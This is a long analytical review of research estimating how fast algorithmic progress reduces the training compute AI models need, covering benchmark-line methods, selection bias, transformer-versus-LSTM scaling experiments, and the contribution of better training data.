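Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the line method as its main analysis. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an average of ten benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher estimated a separate slope for each of twelve score levels. The median was 16 times a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 57 times. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

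The slopes for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The extreme values arise because the lines often pass through a few models released close together. Suppose compute requirements really fall threefold a year, and an analyst compares two models but estimates the later one's compute at half its true value. If the models came out two years apart, the error raises the measured rate from 3 to 4.2 times a year. If they came out six weeks apart, it raises the rate to about 1,200, because converting to an annual rate compounds the error almost nine times.

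The slope of 30,000 came from six models released within seven months. The first was xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score level with much less, although nobody had invented a much better method in that week. Epoch AI gives an even more extreme example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute about a month after Grok 4's release. That would imply a yearly factor of 5^12, or 244 million.

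Errors in the compute estimates also tend to push these lines toward lower compute. The method selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each point, so it is likely to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis put the yearly fall in compute at about 200-fold because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the headline results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because newer models reason at length before they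 answer, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. But Shah also thought 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

Scher uses the term "catch-up" progress for how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after one developer has reached it. Later developers know that the level can be reached, and they can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. Catch-up progress is therefore the relevant rate for estimating how widely a capability will spread. It may overstate how much the strongest model would improve from better methods if its developer kept training compute constant.

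### Recent estimates compared

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability for 179 models. They assumed that capability is

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that had the same training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

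The result depends mainly on k. The first two Llama families give factors of 5 and 4 a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. When the error ranges for all three families are included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their rate of algorithmic progress as 1.27 natural-log points a year, which is a yearly factor of e^1.27, or about 3.6.

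Tadepalli's own estimate is 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of 2.5, but it mainly concerns inference, the running of a finished model. It is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for images, and a rate from controlled experiments that counts only scale-invariant improvements. That last rate is just 0.09 log points a year, or a factor of 1.1, and it lowers the average considerably. The average combines different quantities and should not replace an estimate of progress in training.

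Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, gave a best guess that the total training compute needed for a given result, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year. As a rough check, he compared GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b from 2025, two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implied a fall by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. The comparison would overstate gpt-oss-20b's efficiency if OpenAI had distilled it from a larger model.

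| Source | Result held fixed | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4; later 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.6 | 2–37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | Capability, counting all training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |
| Scher (overall guess) | Average score on ten benchmarks | 20 | 2–200 (80% interval) |
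| Tadepalli | Fixed tasks, mainly inference compute | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Unless marked otherwise, the ranges are 95% intervals or combine several of them. The two highest figures are personal judgments based partly on the other estimates. The estimates also share some of their data, so their agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

The higher estimates do not necessarily mean that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining and measured how well models predict text. The newer studies cover later models, use benchmarks that developers try to improve on, and include some of the gains from post-training. Any of these differences could raise the estimate even if pretraining methods were improving at the same rate as before.

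### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption can badly distort the result. Some developers have better methods than others, and developers probably choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the quality of methods is related to the amount of compute, a statistical fit will mix up their effects.

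Suppose, for example, that every doubling of effective compute adds 4 points on a test. A small developer scores 40, and a large developer uses 16 times as much compute, which is four doublings. Over the next year, both quadruple their compute and make their methods twice as efficient, so the true rate of algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 per year. Each developer's effective compute grows eightfold, or three doublings, which adds 12 points. An analyst sees the compute and the scores, but not the difference in methods.

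| | Large developer's methods are twice as good | Large developer's methods are half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the first year | 40 and 60 | 40 and 52 |
| Apparent value of one doubling of compute | 5 points | 3 points |
| Part of the 12-point gain credited to compute | 10 points | 6 points |
| Part credited to better methods | 2 points | 6 points |
| Estimated yearly factor (true value: 2) | 1.3 | 4 |

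If better-funded developers also have better methods, the analyst attributes too much of the improvement in performance to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more compute, the analyst overestimates the rate. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with a large dataset may also have skilled engineers, but a company with superior methods may lead the market without the largest training run.

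Whitfill simulated the problem for training data, using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues collected. A true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much developers' methods differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill compared Ho and colleagues' value of β, about 0.04, with values of about 0.37 from experiments that kept the method the same, to judge which way the real bias goes. The estimated rate of progress is b/β, so if β were nine times too small, the estimated rate would be nine times too high. At a ninth of that rate, the compute requirement would fall by only about 10% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

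One such reason is that the formula omits the irreducible loss, E. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data cuts the remaining 0.3 by 23%, but the total loss by only 3.4%. A formula without E would give an exponent of about 0.05, even if every developer used the same methods.

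Ho and colleagues had considered this explanation and doubted it, because their exponents stayed about the same when they put E back. That test is not decisive, however, because they could not estimate E precisely from their data. They preferred the explanation that most of their models fell within a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes, which made it impossible to tell those laws apart. Under either explanation, the low exponent is weak evidence for a ninefold error, though the general objection still applies.

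In 2026 Anson Ho conceded in his Epoch AI article that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still believed that progress was several-fold a year, because different approaches and individual comparisons of models supported that estimate. This is a reasonable defense against an error in one formula, but it is less convincing against selection bias, since the other approaches also compare models from developers whose methods and budgets differ. In the line method, for example, a developer with inefficient methods and a large budget may be the first to reach a score, which makes the next developer's ordinary efficiency look like rapid progress.

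Ho, Denain and colleagues partly addressed the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that shared a recipe, so differences between developers cannot distort the estimate. But the estimate came from only twelve models, and the measured rise in b still depends on which developers happened to release the leading models at each date. Whitfill recommends running experiments in which researchers deliberately vary compute or methods, or looking for events that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their methods.

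## Did the gain come from many inventions or from a few that pay off at scale?

Controlled experiments suggest that most of the measured gain came from a few changes whose value grows with training compute, above all the move from the LSTM to the transformer. The main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues deliberately varied the method, as Whitfill recommends, instead of comparing released models. But their estimate of the total gain for large models depends on a long extrapolation, and the transformer is a bundle of changes rather than one invention.

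### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained it on web text. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation, and retuned the optimizer's step size after each swap. They measured each compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every model reached.

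| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main operation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule for the step size | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

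Position encodings give the network the order of the tokens, which attention alone doesn't account for. Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle set by its position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. SwiGLU and GeLU are successors to the rectified linear unit.

Together, the improvements yielded less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation, normalization, position encoding and schedule. Based on the separate gains, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Relative to an LSTM, the product of all the separate gains was a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

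They explain the shortfall with a car analogy. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, removing one modern component from a machine learning system can hurt performance by more than that component really contributes. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison, though. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9.

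In similar tests for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found much less interaction between techniques. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. In the smaller model, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84 and rotary encoding 1.87. Combining both with FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that makes better use of a chip's memory, gave a gain of 3.48, close to the product of the separate gains. The combined gain in the larger model was only 1.80, but this was also close to the product of the separate gains in that model.

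These numbers are rough. FlashAttention doesn't change the result of the calculation, so it should not reduce the number of training steps, yet it scored 1.06 in the smaller model. Differences of several percent may therefore be noise. The runs also covered only a twelfth of the steps needed for full training, so they mainly measure how fast a model learns early on.

Both sets of experiments still indicate that the ordinary improvements are small, mostly below a factor of 2 each. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their factor of 7.9 by published estimates for the improvements they could not easily test: 2 for mixture of experts, about 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. The result was 76, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated, so Gundlach and colleagues checked whether some gains grow with scale.

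### Two curves with different slopes

For this test they trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each result and fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−p)

to the best models at each level of compute C. The exponent p sets how steeply the remaining loss falls. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so doubling the compute cuts the remaining loss by 6.2% for the transformer and by 4.5% for the LSTM.

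A small difference in the exponent becomes a large difference in compute. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents show where the increase comes from:

1. Subtracting the irreducible loss, the remaining loss has to fall from 3.4 to 2.5.
2. The transformer needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 27 times its previous compute, to get there.
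3. The LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98 times its previous compute.
4. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, which takes it from 7.9 to about 29.

If the old method has exponent p and the new one has exponent q, the efficiency gain grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1), where C is the new method's compute. For the LSTM and the transformer, the power is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the transformer.

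By contrast, the later refinements to the transformer hardly changed the scaling exponent. It was 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, and switching the optimizer made little difference either. Gundlach and colleagues treat these changes as scale-invariant. Taken literally, the small difference in exponents would roughly double the gain by the scale of 2023 models, but the LSTM gap grows much more than that.

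### How the corrected balance of model size and data pays off

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data also produced larger gains at larger scale. It replaced a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, under which developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, they would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later work traced the earlier error mainly to small test models, to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count, and to a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

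Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, worked out the loss from splitting a compute budget C according to Kaplan's rule, and then found how much compute Chinchilla's rule would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, because the two rules recommend similar models there. The saving is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

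The higher figures are doubtful. Ho and colleagues, in a similar calculation, estimated a saving of only 2 to 4 times at the scale of the leading models of early 2024, which used more than 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. The correction saved no compute for developers who had already found a better balance by trial and error.

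### The total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, though well below the largest. At that budget, they estimated a total 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
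| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The last factor combines the measured 1.33 for the newer transformer components with the published estimate of 2 for mixture of experts. The total excludes better data and tokenizers because Gundlach and colleagues considered those estimates too uncertain. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

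The total has changed once since the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gave 6,930. The paper's abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still includes that figure. The share from the two changes has been more stable. MIT FutureTech, where most of the team works, put the share at 91% for a compute budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in its summary of the first version.

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction explains about 70% of the yearly rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The reconstruction's total of 3,360 over eleven years is a factor of 2.1 a year, against Ho and colleagues' 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues instead compare their total with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 and conclude that a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. But the 22,000 is for 2014 to 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues cite it for 2012 to 2023 and pair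 it with a yearly factor of 2.83. Over eleven years, that yearly factor would give about 93,000, which would leave a factor of 28 unexplained.

The two analyses differ more on the transformer. From 103 transformers and 127 other models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their estimate hardly changed with scale and was 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 1,300 near that scale once the transformer has the right balance of size and data.

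This conflict arises partly because Ho and colleagues' main estimate gave all architectures the same scaling exponents, so it could not detect a gap that widens with compute. If the transformer's advantage was growing as compute budgets rose, much of that growth would appear in their estimate as progress over time. They also tested versions with different or changing exponents, which predicted the data almost as well as their preferred version. So their data cannot show whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose benefits grew as compute increased.

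Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer from the training compute reported in the original 2017 paper on machine translation. A small transformer matched or beat rivals trained with about 23 times as much compute, and a larger one matched a system trained with 52 times as much. That larger rival averaged the predictions of several networks and used convolutions rather than an LSTM. The estimate is still roughly in line with Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77-fold for the amounts of training compute typical in 2017.

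### One series of models, two rates of progress

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can depend entirely on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, while training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. They assume that the design is always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Its advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, by 63% a year. Starting the advantage over the LSTM at 100 for illustration, the first years look like this:

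| Year | Training compute | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2 | 163 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 266 |
| 3 | 69 | 2 | 433 |

Although nobody invents anything during these three years, an analyst can correctly calculate rapid exponential progress by using the LSTM as the reference, or no progress by using the dense transformer.

Whether algorithmic progress looks slow or fast depends on the compute scale and the reference model. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain over the LSTM of about 20, or a factor of 1.3 a year over eleven years. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved more in that time. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain over the LSTM is a factor of 2.1 a year. If the reference is instead an early transformer with Kaplan's balance, the gain at that larger scale is 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10, which is a factor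 of 1.5 a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

The gain at large scale was real, despite the slower rates. A developer with 10^22 FLOP in 2023 was much better off with a transformer than with an LSTM. But the example undermines the assumption that a rate measured while budgets were growing would continue if budgets stopped growing.

### Extrapolating from small models

The largest runs in the scaling experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match the retro transformer at that scale, and nobody has trained one with close to that much compute.

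Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they made the difference 25% smaller or larger but kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, or a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6 per year. When they varied the difference without fixing any measured loss, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is the better guide, since the wider one includes curves that contradict the experiments. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Changing the irreducible loss had a much smaller effect.

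The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, far less than 25% of the difference. The larger risk is that the LSTM was not trained with the best settings. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the step size for each architecture at eleven model widths, and they dropped the usual regularization because the LSTM did better without it. The transformer's exponent also agrees with earlier studies. But Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they concede that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

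Some of their choices may have hurt the LSTM's performance. They gave it a single layer at every size, whereas the transformers became deeper as they became wider. A second layer made the LSTM worse in their tests, but this does not show that one layer would still be best with a million times as much compute. They also let the training signal travel back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could use up to 128. But such short texts probably favored the LSTM, because transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long ones.

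Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture affects the slope of the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which it made little difference, and a 2021 study of speech in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs.

### Do modern recurrent networks close the gap?

Recurrent networks, which include the LSTM, have improved a good deal since 2017. If they now match the transformer, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM may come less from attention than from the other changes that accompanied it.

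Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed the obstacle that made LSTMs slow to train. In a standard LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the output of the previous step. Feng and colleagues made them depend only on the current token. The memory then follows the rule

v_t = a_t v_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t and b_t are known in advance for every token. Two steps combine into one step of the same form:

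v_t = (a_t a_(t−1)) v_(t−2) + (a_t b_(t−1) + b_t)

The computer can therefore combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, not the length itself. Feng and colleagues also removed the output gate and the functions that keep the memory within a fixed range. The resulting "minLSTM" has 15 to 38% as many parameters as a standard LSTM layer, depending on the size of its memory, and they report that it rivals transformers on a range of tasks. This shows that the original gates were more complicated than many tasks require, but scores on particular tasks don't measure how a model's loss falls with compute.

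*The Languini Kitchen* (2023) isolates the effect of attention by testing a similar network, the quasi-LSTM, which replaces the attention in a GPT-style transformer with a simplified LSTM and keeps the rest, including the residual connections and normalization. The quasi-LSTM's loss curve was steeper than the transformer's, and the text puts the crossover at about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The scores in the paper's two tables do not clearly support that crossover. The transformer scored 2.197 with 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, while the quasi-LSTM scored 2.215 with 2.4 × 10^18 (lower is better). The tables may use different scoring methods, so the result is suggestive at most.

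The quasi-LSTM was also much slower than the transformer. On the same graphics card, a small version processed about 11,000 tokens a second, against 55,000 for a transformer of similar size and 1,500 for an ordinary LSTM. Measured by hours of hardware time, the transformer did better at every budget tested, and the projected crossover was at about 50,000 hours. FLOP-based comparisons leave out this difference in speed, which was one of the main reasons developers abandoned the LSTM.

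*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and some members work at NXAI, the company that publishes the code for xLSTM, the LSTM's modern successor. They made 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That range includes the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

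xLSTM reached a lower loss than a dense transformer of the Llama 2 type at every budget. The slopes were nearly equal. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. These figures are not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, because Beck and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss, but they are comparable with each other. The slightly steeper transformer curve might eventually catch up, though the difference is nothing like the one between 0.067 and 0.093.

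Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's advantage to using less compute on long texts. Their main runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes up a substantial part of a transformer's compute. xLSTM's compute per token stays constant as texts get longer, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. They found that the advantage grew with text length. They did not compare xLSTM with mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now use.

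This result closes the gap for recurrence as an idea, but not for the LSTM as researchers used it before 2017. xLSTM stores keys and values in a table, much like Schmidhuber's fast weights, and alternates this memory with the feed-forward layers used in transformers, which process each token separately. It also uses modern training methods. The improvement from the LSTM to xLSTM is therefore algorithmic progress too.

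Gundlach and colleagues' largest factor, 352, covers everything that differs between a one-layer LSTM and a transformer, including attention, depth, residual connections, normalization and feed-forward layers. This weakens the claim that a single invention produced most of the gain. They reverted the later changes one by one but did not break down this transition in the same way. Adding the transformer's parts to an LSTM one at a time would show how many are needed for the steeper slope. Until someone does that at several scales, the evidence better supports the view that the gain came from a few large transitions than from a few inventions.

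### If compute stopped growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to estimate how much progress there would have been with fixed compute budgets. Along the actual trend in compute, the estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is a factor of 21,400, or a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the estimated gain over the same period is a factor of 155, or a doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain comes from the transformer.

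Forethought also argues that the experiments understate scale dependence because they count mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. Two studies that measured it at different scales found that its advantage over dense transformers grows with compute. One estimated a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP, while the other estimated 20x at only 10^20. A reader commenting on MIT FutureTech's post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached a similar conclusion from a January 2025 study, estimating a gain of about 3x for a model that uses one-eighth of its experts for each token and about 6x for one that uses one thirty-second. Mixture-of-experts models need more training tokens for each parameter they use, so comparing them with dense models trained on the same amount of data would underestimate the gain.

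These estimates affect proposals to limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, a fixed cap soon becomes ineffective unless governments also restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that a cap would work better than this rate suggests, since much of the measured progress required growing compute budgets. By the same reasoning, slowing algorithmic progress would be harder while compute keeps growing. Even if nobody had noticed the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in 2017, researchers could hardly miss it at today's scale, where even a badly built transformer would clearly perform better.

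The argument about caps is less certain than the calculation behind it, because the calculation covers only pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably also works better at larger scale, since training can't reward a model that never succeeds. But Forethought found no study that measures how this gain changes with compute.

The same history supports opposite forecasts about AI systems that improve their own algorithms. One commenter on MIT FutureTech's post argued that software alone would produce only modest gains if hardware stopped improving, because nearly all the changes other than the two large ones were small. Another replied that a third such change could be enormous. Forethought allows for both possibilities. It finds that past progress at fixed compute looks slower than the usual estimates, but that more compute may also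 make methods useful that could not have been useful before. Two large changes are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

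## How much of the gain is better training data?

Between 2019 and 2025, better data contributed about twice as much as better training recipes, on a logarithmic scale, in small models tested on easy benchmarks. Data's share of the gain is less certain for large models, and it depends on whether researchers measure progress by benchmark scores or by loss.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. "Better" mostly means closer to the tasks that developers want a model to perform, which in practice are often the benchmarks. Millidge compares the gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. On this view, newer models score higher largely because their training is more like the test.

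Millidge's main example compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures and training setups are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to a larger dataset with much more synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering. The comparison does not hold compute constant, because training on more tokens takes more FLOP. Millidge also cites Microsoft's Phi models, which did well for their size after training on textbook-style synthetic text, and two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, with revenues of around $1 billion each. That spending shows that developers value data, but it does not measure how much compute the data saves.

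Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. The effect is hard to observe because nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data. Millidge therefore proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data with the same compute, to see whether the recipe or the data matters more.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, and the differences between their architectures seem too small to explain that. But Ho was not sure data could explain it either, because some studies find very fast progress even when they try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

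### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Han published a version of Millidge's experiment in September 2026. They chose one publicly documented training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, whose English part has about a trillion tokens. Its creators used trained classifiers to select the text from an existing web dataset, as they explain in *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025).

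The measurement had three steps:

1. Train models of several sizes on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and find the best size for each budget from the loss on held-out text from the same dataset.
2. Score the models on *OLMES* (2024), a standard set of ten multiple-choice benchmarks that cover science, common sense and factual knowledge.
3. Calculate the compute-equivalent gain by scaling the newer recipe or dataset down until it only matches the older one's score.

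Every run used the same tokenizer and maximum text length, and each point on the scaling curves is the average of at least three runs with different random seeds. The results at 10^19 FLOP were as follows.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Factor per year (± one standard deviation) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 20 months |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 39 months |
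| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 18 months |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times as large as the gain from recipes.

Steven Byrnes had guessed at a similar balance in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about 1/600 of the training cost. Byrnes split this reduction into factors of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, 6 from cheaper hardware and 2.5 from engineering. But he chose these numbers to show that an explanation was consistent with the total, so they add little to the measured result.

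### Why it matters that the effects add up

Patel and Han also trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They predicted each score as an average plus one number for the recipe and one for the dataset. This sum explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes noise as well as any interaction between recipe and data.

If the data and the training recipe interacted strongly, there would be no fair way to divide the credit between them. If new data alone added 1 point, a new recipe alone added 1 point, and both together added 9, seven of the nine points couldn't be credited to either one alone. When the effects simply add, the order of the changes doesn't matter, and a developer can expect roughly the same benefit from a new dataset whether the recipe is old or new. Researchers can also compare datasets using a single recipe and expect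 the ranking to hold for other recipes.

The 88% figure makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Large differences between datasets account for much of the variation, so a model that adds separate effects for recipe and data could fit well overall and still miss an interaction between the newest recipe and the newest data. Patel and Han trained each combination of recipe and dataset only once, so they cannot distinguish an interaction from noise.

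The compute gains of 12.0 and 3.7 do not multiply. Their product is 44, but the measured joint gain was only about 15, so the joint figure of 1.57 a year is the one to use for total progress in this experiment. The method of measurement may explain part of the difference. The 2025 recipe and data together needed only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match what the 2019 pair achieved with 10^19, and a better recipe may help less at such a small budget.

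### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han's design excludes the two largest recipe changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the move from the LSTM. Patel and Han also looked for the best model size for every combination, so the old recipes benefited from Chinchilla's balance between size and data. The remaining changes are mostly refinements of the kind for which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a total gain of less than tenfold, measured by loss. A factor of 3.7 is consistent with that.

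The experiment by Gundlach and colleagues also omits many newer methods. A reader's comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists several from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including fine-grained mixtures of experts, compressed attention memory and a new optimizer. OLMo-2 does not use these either.

Patel and Han think their result understates the importance of recipes for another reason. As models, texts and chip clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish and memory runs out. Much research on recipes helps mainly by preventing these failures, which makes large runs possible. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP captures little of this benefit, although even at that scale their version of GPT-3 had sudden gradient spikes on one dataset. They also tuned mainly the optimizer's step size, so they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than the error bars.

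The experiment's small scale could also lead it to understate the gain from better data. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which fits within OpenWebText. A run of 10^21 FLOP would use about 58 billion and would have to go through the whole dataset more than six times. The experiment therefore measures almost none of the benefit of newer datasets being larger.

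All ten tests are also fairly easy and of a similar kind. Models trained on the Pile scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile's creators aimed for variety and included scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, little of which helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a coding benchmark, the models trained on the Pile might well have scored higher.

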